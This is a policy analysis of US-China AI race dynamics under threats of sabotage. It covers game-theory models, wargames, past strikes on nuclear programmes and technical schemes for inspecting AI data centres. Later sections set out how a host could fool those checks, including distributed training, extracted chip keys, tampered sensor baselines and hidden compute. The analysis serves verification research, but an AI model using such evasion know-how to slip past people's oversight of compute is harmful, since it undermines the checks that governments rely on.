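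Trust therefore matters even when both governments dislike the race. In the bottom row, a country does better by holding back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will accelerate is below 20 per cent. A government with poor intelligence may be unable to get its estimate that low, even if its rival is holding back.

A threat of sabotage would also deter more easily in the version with *c* = 1 than in the model at the start of this section. Accelerating alone improves a country's payoff by only 0.6, because a country that holds back still has an even chance of reaching AGI first. Even a small expected loss from sabotage could therefore make restraint the better choice. If the threat forbade AGI altogether, the country would have to give up much more. MAIM's red line, which forbids a recursion but allows ordinary development, would require it to give up something between these two amounts.

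Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in each period until AGI arrives. Let *p* be the chance that it does not arrive in a given period, *C* the benefit each country receives in the meantime if neither accelerates, and *F* what it would receive in the meantime by accelerating alone. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, restraint is stable only when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

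With *c* = 1 and the other figures as before, *C* has to exceed *F* by only about 0.07 if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in the current period. If that chance is 90 per cent, *C* has to exceed *F* by 5.4. Restraint is therefore hardest to maintain when AGI seems close, which is also when a late alarm would do the most harm.

Two countries can also restrain each other if each threatens to accelerate permanently when it detects the other accelerating. Abraham and colleagues leave detection errors out of their calculations because they assume that both countries know all the payoffs, risks and probabilities. But if each country had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly accusing the other in each period, their restraint would have only about a 12 per cent chance of lasting ten periods. Restraint would last longer under a more forgiving rule, but a country that really cheated would also have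 more time before the other responded.

Philip Root's game-theory paper for RAND, published in June 2026, starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, in which both countries choose sabotage. He then adds repeated play, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and finds that each makes competition and instability worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes the accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI.

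Root's result for repeated play differs from the familiar idea that countries cooperate more when they expect to meet again. This may be because a decisive breakthrough would end the contest, so a country that expects to win outright next year has little reason to fear punishment the year after. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is possible, partly because AGI in their model may take many periods to arrive and both countries benefit from ordinary progress while they wait.

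Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. This need not conflict with Root's conclusion, because the best choice depends on how large the shared risks are compared with the prize. The size of those risks cannot be determined mathematically, and governments that disagree about it may act quite differently in the same situation.

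*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why fear of catastrophe alone may not stop a race. It compares the race to AGI with a nuclear standoff in which a country is considering a first strike. Let π be the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* the destruction if it does not, and *I* the cost of launching it. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. If *I* is small and the strike has a 10 per cent chance of success, the prize must be worth about nine times the destruction.

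A country deters a nuclear attack by making this destruction likely for the attacker, who can avoid it by waiting. According to the same study, waiting in the AGI race does not make a catastrophe less likely, because the rival can cause one on its own. The size of the catastrophe therefore gives a country no reason to wait, and the country that comes second may be unable to strike back. A threat of sabotage is an attempt to restore the penalty by imposing a loss on the country that races. Whether it succeeds again depends on *d* − *f*.

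### What players do in exercises

Role-playing exercises can show how people reason when they have little time and poor information, which the formal models mostly leave out. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes a game called Breakwater, which studies when competitors in the AI race might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, and how players' beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect their willingness to take risks. RAND presents the lessons from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, so they cannot yet be used to estimate how likely an attack is.

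In an essay for MIRI that draws on the exercises Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, Abecassis reports that he had seen covert sabotage slow both sides but had not yet seen even physical strikes halt AI development. His sample was small, and the rules of an exercise partly determine how much damage an attack can do. If real sabotage also caused only delay, *s* and *L* would both be small, and a government could accept the attacks and keep racing.

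Other exercises give some idea of how long a government might take to respond. In Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, players' advice to the American government depended on how much time they thought it had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. The more aggressive responses would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures.

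Bypassing those procedures would save time, but officials would lose a chance to question weak evidence. In the warning-time example, cutting the response from four weeks to one would raise the chance of acting in time against a 13-week recursion from 61 to 72 per cent. If the faster response also raised *f* from 0.1 to 0.3, the two kinds of project would become harder to tell apart, and the threat would give a rival less reason for restraint.

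The victim of an attack may also be slow to understand it. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven two-hour games, played between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China exploits American anger about AI before physical attacks on AI infrastructure begin. The players, who included former federal officials, struggled to work out who was responsible and choose a response in time to be useful. The scenario deliberately made foreign attacks hard to distinguish from protest, so a direct strike on a data centre might be easier to attribute. But low-level sabotage is supposed to warn a rival before the conflict escalates, and a rival that needs weeks to recognise the warning may cross the threshold for the next attack in the meantime.

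Governments can misread restraint too. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) recalls a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team believed it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. The crisis was not about AI, and one simulation cannot show how often this happens. But military movements are at least visible, and a government trying to show that its data centres are not running a recursion would have much less evidence to offer.

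## What past weapons programmes show about threats made on uncertain intelligence

Governments have often had to judge foreign weapons programmes from outside, and some have attacked based on what they saw. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) found only two such attacks in peacetime, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

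There are too few well-documented cases to estimate how often threats succeed, especially as the record omits programmes that nobody discovered and any that a threat prevented. But the cases show how far a government's beliefs about a programme could differ from the truth, and what the government gained by acting on those beliefs.

### Osirak, 1981

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms inside a reactor, or highly enriched uranium. In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, known abroad as Osirak, and Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium. On 7 June 1981, before the reactor had started up, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed it in under two minutes.

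Outsiders knew the Osiraq project unusually well. French technicians worked at the site and filed daily reports, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, sent inspectors. Yet *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) collects estimates of the reactor's possible output that differ by a factor of eight.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
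|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |

Five kilograms is enough only for the most sophisticated bomb design, which Iraq may not have been able to build. To make a single bomb, Iraq would also have had to move radioactive fuel rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times without being noticed. Reiter thinks the inspectors or the French would have noticed, and that France would then have cut off the fuel.

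Scholars still disagree about what Iraq intended. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, said publicly in 1975 that buying the reactors was the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Reiter adds that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in 1979, but his source is Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi scientist whom several others accuse of exaggerating. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011) draws on newer Iraqi sources and finds that no weapons programme existed before the raid. Her Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, describes the reactor as a way to gain know-how that Iraq could use later in a reactor without inspectors.

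After the raid on Osirak, Saddam brought back the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned, and told him to build a weapon in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work went on elsewhere, and many outsiders thought the danger had passed.

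Jeremy Tamsett argues that the raid forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved too difficult to finish by 1991. Reiter considers this the best available defence of the raid, but replies that inspectors would have blocked the plutonium route anyway, and that Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. Braut-Hegghammer accepts part of each argument. She thinks the attack set off a covert programme but also pushed it onto a slower route, and that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability a decade later. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes American investigators who searched Iraq after 2003 and also concluded that the raid had driven Iraq towards more secretive enrichment.

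The dispute is about what Saddam would have done if the reactor had survived. If he would have wanted a bomb anyway, the raid may have delayed him by years, but if the raid convinced him that he needed one, it created the programme it was meant to prevent. It is much clearer that outsiders could see less of Iraq's nuclear work after the raid. Fuhrmann and Kreps note that the American-led coalition had limited success against Iraq's nuclear plants in 1991 because it didn't know which ones existed or where they were.

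Israel had tried milder measures before the bombing. *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* (Fields, 2025) describes how Israeli saboteurs damaged the reactor core in a French port in 1979, after which France and Iraq continued the project. This does not support the expectation under MAIM that limited sabotage will warn a rival off, though Israel never openly presented the sabotage as a warning.

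### Iraq, 2003

By 2003 Iraq no longer had a nuclear programme, but it could not prove this. After the 1991 war the UN Security Council had required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Inspectors left in 1998 and did not return until November 2002. In the meantime foreign governments relied mainly on satellite images, purchase records and exiles' stories. The American and British governments concluded that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons. PBS (2004) reported that Charles Duelfer, who later led the search for these weapons, said American analysts had lacked "ground truth" because they had few sources in the country.

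Duelfer's Iraq Survey Group could enter any building, read captured documents and question detained officials. The group concluded in *Regime Strategic Intent* and companion chapters that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and essentially destroyed its banned weapons in 1991, although Saddam hoped to revive some of this work once sanctions ended. Before the war, analysts had linked eleven ammunition depots to chemical weapons. The group found other plausible explanations for what the analysts had seen, and it found no chemical weapons activity at Musayyib, the depot with the strongest apparent link.

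Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed because it had destroyed many of the weapons in secret. In a 1997 letter quoted by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, it told the Security Council that it had kept no written or visual records because it had not foreseen having to prove the destruction. It had also hidden some missiles and equipment at first, and when it admitted this, the inspectors trusted its other statements less. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, explains that Iraq was trapped because sanctions were likely to continue whether it revealed more or kept denying.

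Even the survey group could not account for all 157 of the biological bombs that Iraq had declared. The group judged that Iraq had destroyed at least 132 and thought the fragments of up to 25 others might still be undiscovered. To prove that a country has no such weapons, inspectors would have to search every place where one could be.

According to RFE/RL, Duelfer's team found that Saddam was also deliberately ambiguous about his weapons, mainly to deter Iran. The team found that many senior Iraqi officers did not know until late 2002 whether their country had any. A spy who recruited one of those officers could have passed on false information in good faith.

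The threat of force against Iraq had probably achieved much of its purpose. The Iraq Survey Group thought Iraq had refrained from making new chemical weapons because it wanted an end to sanctions or feared an attack if anyone found them. Iraq let the inspectors back in, and in March 2003 it began destroying missiles that the UN had ruled illegal. According to The Conversation's *Iraq weapons inspections*, inspectors repeatedly reported that they could find no evidence of banned weapons, but Iraq had obstructed them and some uncertainty remained. The United States and its allies invaded anyway. As in Debs and Monteiro's theory, a state that was not arming suffered a preventive war because its rival could not be sure that it wasn't.

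But better intelligence might not have prevented the war. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides scholars into two schools. The security school holds that the Bush administration invaded mainly because it feared Iraq's weapons and links to terrorists, while the hegemony school holds that it invaded to preserve and extend American dominance. If the hegemony school is right, even perfect proof that Iraq had disarmed might not have stopped the invasion, and the war is weaker evidence about the danger of false alarms.

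### Syria, 2007

In the spring of 2007, Israeli officials showed the White House photographs taken inside a building at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria. The building looked like a plain box from the air, but the photographs showed a reactor under construction that closely resembled North Korea's at Yongbyon.

In April 2008, American intelligence officials said publicly that they had high confidence that the building in Syria was a reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting the plutonium and no work on a bomb. They also said the reactor was badly suited to any other purpose. President George W. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he had told Israel's prime minister he could not justify an attack unless American intelligence agencies called the site a weapons programme. Israel bombed the reactor on 6 September 2007.

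The two governments had much the same evidence but made different decisions. Israel had fought several wars with Syria and was well within range of Syrian missiles, so it had more to lose by waiting and needed less proof that the reactor was for weapons.

Syria denied that the building was a reactor, cleared the ruins and put up another building on the site. The IAEA found traces of uranium there in 2008 and concluded in 2011 that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor. *Seeking the Bomb*, a book about how states pursue nuclear weapons, treats the reactor as part of a clandestine weapons programme, though nobody has publicly shown how Syria planned to turn plutonium into a bomb.

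As far as is publicly known, Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt the reactor, which makes this the most successful of the attacks on nuclear sites discussed here. Israel had advantages it would probably lack against a major AI power. Fuhrmann and Kreps note that Syria had concentrated its facilities in one place. Syria also depended on foreign help, and Israel had obtained pictures from inside the building. The raid was prevention rather than deterrence, since Israel attacked without first telling Syria what it had to stop doing.

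### Iran, from Stuxnet to 2026

Iran's programme was much larger, and for years outsiders could measure it closely. Its main enrichment plant, at Natanz, used thousands of centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope needed for reactors and bombs. IAEA inspectors regularly counted them, and in December 2010 analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security used those counts to estimate that the Stuxnet computer worm might have destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000. This matches the 11 per cent that Abecassis cited in his MIRI essay.

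Stuxnet's lasting effect was smaller. Iran replaced the broken machines, and its output of enriched uranium kept rising. In a 2013 article in the *RUSI Journal*, Ivanka Barzashka questioned whether Stuxnet had set the programme back at all. It was weaker still as a message, because its makers never publicly claimed it, so they could not openly tell Iran how to avoid another attack. They could at least judge how well it had worked from inspectors' reports, but a government that sabotaged a rival's AI chips would have no such reports.

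On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined nine days later. Israel said Iran was close to a bomb, but American intelligence had assessed in March that Iran was not building one. There was less dispute about Iran's nuclear material. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that inspectors had visited almost every day until the attack. Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's yardstick if Iran enriched it further.

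President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. In November 2026 the IAEA still could not say where Iran's 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium were. Iran had kept inspectors out of nearly all its declared sites other than the Bushehr power plant.

When they bombed Iran in June 2025, the attackers gave up a chance to learn about a new enrichment plant. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*, recounts that Iran told the IAEA about the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June. Inspectors were due there the next day, but the bombing began first and they have never seen the plant. Diplomats suspect that it is in a network of tunnels, though the IAEA has not confirmed its location. Satellites have recorded vehicles near the tunnels, but inspectors cannot tell whether the plant contains any nuclear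 material.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, and the United States and Israel again hit nuclear facilities in Iran. The heaviest fighting wound down in April without a settlement. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Iran accused its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the strikes. Its deputy foreign minister said inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. Meanwhile, the United States was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work.

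The strikes may still have achieved a good deal. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in October that there was no indication Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). But with inspectors shut out, the lack of repairs at known sites is weak evidence about work elsewhere.

In September 2025, between the two wars, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American action against Iran. Events since then support their view that a powerful state can wreck large installations if it knows where they are. But the United States and Israel attacked again within nine months, and after both wars the IAEA knew less about Iran's most dangerous material than it had before the first.

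### The Soviet biological programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons, and then greatly expanded its work on them. Much of this work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and medicines. The equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, so satellite images of the buildings could not show what they were used for. The convention did not provide for routine inspections.

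In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. The following year, the American government publicly raised the possibility of a leak. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found this plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson and his colleagues went to Sverdlovsk, mapped where the victims had been, and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

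Washington had suspected for years that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme, but it could not prove it and greatly underestimated the programme's size. That changed in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute at Biopreparat, part of the programme, defected to Britain. By later accounts the programme had employed tens of thousands of people. London and Washington pressed Soviet leaders privately, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

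The Soviet Union also could not confirm that the United States had given up biological weapons. The United States had renounced them in 1969, but Ken Alibek, deputy director of the Soviet bioweapons agency Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he had believed the Americans were still making them in secret. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured their former weapons sites.

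This case shows that a government can hide a very large programme for many years in facilities with a civilian use. The lesson applies only partly to AI, because biological work, unlike large training runs, doesn't need hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and a foreign government would have far fewer data centres to investigate than laboratories and drug factories.

### Counting silos

Nuclear arms control offers the closest parallel to a data centre, whose building is visible but whose contents are hidden. A silo for a long-range missile takes a long time to build and is easy to photograph from space, but once its lid is shut, satellite images cannot show how many warheads the missile inside carries.

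The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, SALT I (1972), limited launchers instead of warheads. It froze the number of silos and other fixed launchers for land-based missiles at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. Each country also promised not to interfere with the satellites and other national technical means that the other used to monitor compliance, and not to conceal weapons in ways that impeded this monitoring.

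But both countries were learning to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target, so they could add thousands of warheads without building more silos.

Negotiators dealt with this in SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified, by agreeing on what to assume. If a country had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them, and a similar rule covered launchers. At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Soviet Ukraine, some silos held single-warhead missiles but looked much like those for the newer multiple-warhead missiles, so the Soviet Union agreed to count all 180 launchers there as multiple-warhead.

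Such a rule is designed to overcount. If a country kept a single-warhead missile in one of those silos, the miscount used up part of its quota but did not lead to an attack. In the terms of the earlier model, negotiators accepted a high rate of false alarms and limited the consequences of each one. The START treaty of 1991 assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, such as ten for the Soviet SS-18, and added inspections to check that individual missiles carried no more than that.

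An equivalent rule for AI would count every data centre above a certain size as training a frontier model, whatever its owner said. Abecassis's proposed red line on concentrated compute is similar. The rule would be as lenient as SALT II only if it were part of an agreement with quotas. If a government made the same assumption on its own and backed it with sabotage, the operator of a large chatbot service might lose its data centre.

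The rule for warheads also depended on flight tests. No armed force would rely on a missile it had never flown, and each side could watch the other's tests to learn how many warheads a missile could release. AI developers can test their models indoors, where rivals cannot watch. A limit on data centres would also slow the economy, whereas a limit on silos did not, because silos have no civilian use. Better algorithms can make permitted chips more useful, much as extra warheads made permitted silos more dangerous.

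### How far the cases apply to AI

Dual use is a problem in AI for much the same reasons as in biology and chemistry. Iraq disguised its biological weapons plant at Al Hakam as a factory making biological pesticide and protein. Even with full access to Iraq's later chemical industry, the Iraq Survey Group could not determine whether Iraq had organised it to support a weapons programme.

Reiter observes that Iraq, Iran and North Korea learned from the attack on Osirak to disperse and conceal their facilities. A state whose data centre had been sabotaged would have the same incentive, although a 200 MW site would be harder to conceal than most laboratories or centrifuge halls.

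AI differs from Saddam's weapons programme because private companies develop it. Saddam could stop his programme in response to a threat, but the US government has no clear power to halt a company's training run. However, companies reveal more about their work than Saddam's scientists did, because they have to attract customers and investors.

AI may also advance too fast for the methods that worked on past weapons programmes. SALT I took about two and a half years to negotiate and SALT II nearly seven. Pasechnik defected 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which his institute was violating. If recursive self-improvement lasts only months, there may be no time to agree on a counting rule or wait for a defector.

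Late sabotage is also less useful against AI than against a nuclear programme. An attacker that found Iran's missing uranium could seize or bury it, but an attacker that destroyed a finished model might miss copies stored elsewhere.

The greatest difference between these cases and AI is that the leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, while none of the countries attacked did. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China had a bomb, and the Soviet Union considered it in 1969, when China had only a small arsenal, but neither went ahead.

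The United States and China could also rebuild much more easily than Syria. In her policy brief for the Belfer Center, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that an attack is most likely to discourage a state that has barely begun, because rebuilding may look too expensive. A state that has mastered the technology can recover faster and may conclude that it needs the weapon to prevent another attack. If AI follows the same pattern, sabotage would be least likely to discourage the countries closest to superintelligence.

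## Whether inspection could supply what outside observation cannot

Outsiders who could enter the buildings often learned the most about past weapons programmes. Inspectors in a data centre could likewise see much that satellites and power meters don't show, including which jobs the chips have run and who ordered them. But the host government has to let them in, and a government that fears sabotage has an obvious reason to refuse.

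### Whether a threat can get inspectors in

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to get inspectors into data centres. A state that fears an attack on its data centres can reduce the risk by letting its rival look inside, which gives the rival leverage to demand inspections. The rival would then rely less on spies and be less likely to attack a site that only runs consumer services. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let unarmed foreign aircraft fly over them to show that they were not hiding missile deployments.

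In an essay for MIRI, Abecassis objects that this reasoning is circular. The rival needs inspection to see whether the red line has been crossed, but it gets inspection only if its threat works. He thinks the rival could avoid this problem only by threatening things it can already see, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI. He says this seems unprecedented, expects states to resist it as blackmail, and warns that any openness gained this way would need the utmost scrutiny.

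Hendrycks and Khoja do not address the circularity directly, but their essay suggests a reply. They argue that states will not rush to accept verification without a strong reason, and that deterrence supplies one. On this view, a government may open its data centres because it knows that its rival is suspicious and might act on the suspicion, even if the rival does not know that anyone has crossed the line.

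The earlier model of the decision to race shows when this would work. With the model's weaker intelligence (*d* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.3), racing is worth 2.8 to a government and restraint is worth −1.2. Suppose inspectors would raise *d* to 0.95 and lower *f* to 0.05. A government that let them in and held back would then expect to lose only 0.2. That is better for a government that would have held back anyway, but one that could race without inspectors would give up the 2.8 it expects from racing.

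The rival could change this by treating a refusal as evidence of guilt. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that nuclear non-proliferation already has such a presumption against states that do not cooperate with inspectors. A refusal is easy to see, so a threat tied to it is not circular. In the model, a government would accept inspection if it thought that refusing carried a more than 85 per cent chance of attempted sabotage.

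However, the rival would have good reason to carry out this threat only if harmless governments rarely refused inspection. Suppose that 5 per cent of projects are races and that nine out of ten racing governments would refuse. If one in ten harmless governments also refused, the chance that a refusing government was racing would be 32 per cent, which is high enough to justify a strike given the earlier figures. If half of the harmless governments refused in order to protect their secrets, the chance would be less than 9 per cent, which is too low to justify one.

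No government yet lets a rival inspect its frontier data centres, so a refusal today is almost no evidence that a state is hiding something. Suspicion of states that refuse could therefore help maintain an inspection system once most states had joined, but it is unlikely to create one. Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002 under threat of invasion, but it had no nuclear weapons and faced a far stronger country.

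Washington and Moscow accepted inspections under START because each wanted limits on the other's missiles. A similar motive exists in AI. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance as saying he did not know whether America should pause dangerous AI development, because China might not pause too. A government with that worry has a reason to want inspections even if nobody is threatening sabotage.

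### The parts of an inspection

Much of the research on AI inspections builds on a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard. He proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. Inspectors would later choose some chips at random and ask the developer which training run had produced their snapshots. The developer would keep records detailed enough to prove its answer. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock.

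Baker and his co-authors divide verification into four claims that a state would have to prove: that its declared models and their outputs came from the computations it described; that those models, and the data and code behind them, obey the agreed rules; that its known data centres did no other large-scale work; and that it has no hidden data centres or large, scattered collections of chips. A state that wanted to cheat would choose whichever claim was easiest to fake, so the whole system would be about as reliable as its weakest check.

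The main checks differ in how much they demand of the host and how soon inspectors could use them.

| Check | What the host must allow | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Visits, cameras and seals | Could start at once |
| Chips that report their own location | New or modified chips, but no visits | Needs chips that resist tampering |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Visits and changes to the network, but no access to code | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
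| Recording traffic in and out | Devices on every outside line, and storage of the original data | A design that nobody has yet built |
| Re-running parts of a job | Use of its code, data and saved weights in a secure facility | Needs more research and data centres that both sides trust |
| Electrical sensors | Sensors beside the chips and supervised test recordings | Laboratory tests, mostly on single chips |
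| Interviews and whistleblowers | Freedom for staff to talk to inspectors | Could start at once |

Scher and Thiergart estimate that most of the methods they studied need years of research. They remain hopeful because physical access can often replace missing technology. If superintelligence were only a year or two away, inspectors would have to rely mainly on visits, cameras and interviews.

### Counting and locating the chips

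The host would first declare where its AI chips are. Inspectors would then visit, read the chips' identifiers and install cameras to show whether anyone moved the chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* cites as a precedent the tamper-evident seals that the IAEA puts on containers of nuclear material.

Chips could also prove roughly where they are by answering messages from servers in known places. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip whose answer arrives within two milliseconds of the server's message can be no more than 200 km away. The chip would sign each answer with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart consider the key the main weakness, because anyone who extracted it could answer from somewhere else.

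These checks can show that declared chips are where they should be, but they cannot find undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found that they focus on sites already under control. Seven include inspectors at data centres, but only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips.

Inspectors at chip factories could keep a hidden stock of chips from growing, since only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. If every new chip went into a monitored building, governments would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. That search would still be difficult, because smugglers have already brought many untracked chips into China.

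### Limiting the links between chips

Inspectors could prevent large training runs, without reading any code, by slowing the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link would be fast enough to carry a model's answers but not the updates that chips exchange during pre-training.

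Suppose the outside link carries one gigabit per second. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a chatbot service sends about 200 bytes of packaging with each token, so a group producing 100,000 tokens a second would use less than a fifth of the link. The two terabytes of corrections in the earlier pre-training example would take almost four and a half hours to send, so ordinary pre-training across many groups would be too slow to be practical.

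But a developer could use the methods to train a model across distant sites. If the groups exchanged corrections every 83 minutes and compressed them a hundredfold, each exchange would take less than three minutes. Scher and Thiergart recognise that distributed training is a serious problem and may force inspectors to monitor even fairly small data centres.

The limit would do even less to stop automated research. AI systems that write code and discuss experiments exchange mostly text, which would pass through the slow link as easily as a customer's messages.

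### Recording what enters and leaves

Another approach is to record everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world. In 2025 Ben Harack and colleagues proposed a "digital perimeter" to do this, and Cankaya and his co-authors have designed a device that could form part of one.

The device would calculate a hash, which is a short string of digits, from the traffic on every outside line. Anyone who later has the data can confirm that it produces the same hash, but nobody can realistically recover the data from the hash or find different data that matches. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the host would store the original data. Optical splitters would let the host see exactly what the inspectors received, so neither side would have to trust a processor made by the other.

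Later, the inspectors could pick hashes at random and ask the host to produce the matching data in a secure facility. Trusted computers there would repeat the declared work and check that it gave the same output. If a fraction *p* of the records were false, *k* random checks would find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would catch the host 96 per cent of the time, regardless of the total number of records.

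This check would make it hard to serve outside customers with a secret model, because its answers would not match those of the declared model. Moving a secret model to another site would also be hard, since the file would have to pass through the device. The check would not directly stop the host from training a secret model. Cankaya and colleagues also assume that somebody is guarding the building against hidden cables and transmitters, and they do not address undeclared sites. They expect a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

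### Re-running part of a job and adding up the total

To check a declared training run, inspectors would ask for its code, its data and copies of the weights saved along the way. They would choose some segments of the run at random, rerun each one from its starting weights and see whether the result matched the next saved copy.

Suppose the host has faked 5 per cent of the segments. Re-running 60 segments chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one fake. If the run from the earlier example were divided into 1,000 segments, this would take 6 per cent of the original computing, or about 8,700 chips for 100 days. With 100,000 shorter segments, 87 chips would be enough, but the host would have to store 100,000 copies of the weights at two terabytes each, or 200,000 terabytes in all.

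Both sides would have to trust the data centre where the re-run took place, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Baker and colleagues add that inspectors still need tests for code and data designed to fool a partial re-run. The results may also differ slightly even without cheating, because chips do not always add numbers in the same order. Inspectors would have to tolerate small differences, and a cheater could try to stay within the tolerance.

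A successful re-run shows that the host did what it declared, but not that it did nothing else. Inspectors would therefore compare the declared work with what the chips could have done. A site with 100,000 chips has 240 million chip-hours in 100 days. If the declared jobs used 228 million, the inspectors have to explain the other 12 million, or 5 per cent.

On the earlier assumptions about chip speed, those missing hours could supply about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is only 3 per cent of the example run but almost six times what DeepSeek used to train V3. Across a country with two million H100-equivalents, a 5 per cent gap would provide as much compute as a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips. The host could blame the gap on faults, idle time or inefficient software, so Baker and colleagues list better estimates of how efficiently a job should run among the problems researchers have to solve.

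### Sensors inside the building

Electrical sensors could help account for the missing hours, but Kimpson's tests of an electrical current monitor show that this method depends heavily on the monitor's first recording of permitted work.

With some mistakes, inspectors would quickly notice that something was wrong. When the recording covered only text generation and left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle.

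Deliberate tampering could be much harder to notice. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm's sensitivity. The monitor then missed one kind of hidden training completely and raised no extra alarms during permitted work. If inspectors tested the monitor by training a model openly, it would pass, because it still caught more than 99 per cent of undisguised training. To prevent such tampering, inspectors would have to watch the chip closely while making the first recording.

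Kimpson tested one chip and a model with only 168 million weights. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, which is too little evidence to estimate a rate. If 100,000 chips each produced false alarms that often, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour, so they would need to combine the signals from many chips before investigating.

Building checks into the chips, as Shavit proposes, could give a more exact record. Some chips already have security features that control which software they start with and protect data while they process it. But a Chinese inspector would have to trust features designed by Nvidia, and an American inspector would have to trust Huawei's. Scher and Thiergart suggest attaching a separate secure processor to each chip, which might take less than two years to design and test and could be fitted to existing hardware. Both governments would still need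 to be confident that nobody had tampered with it.

### Automated research inside permitted work

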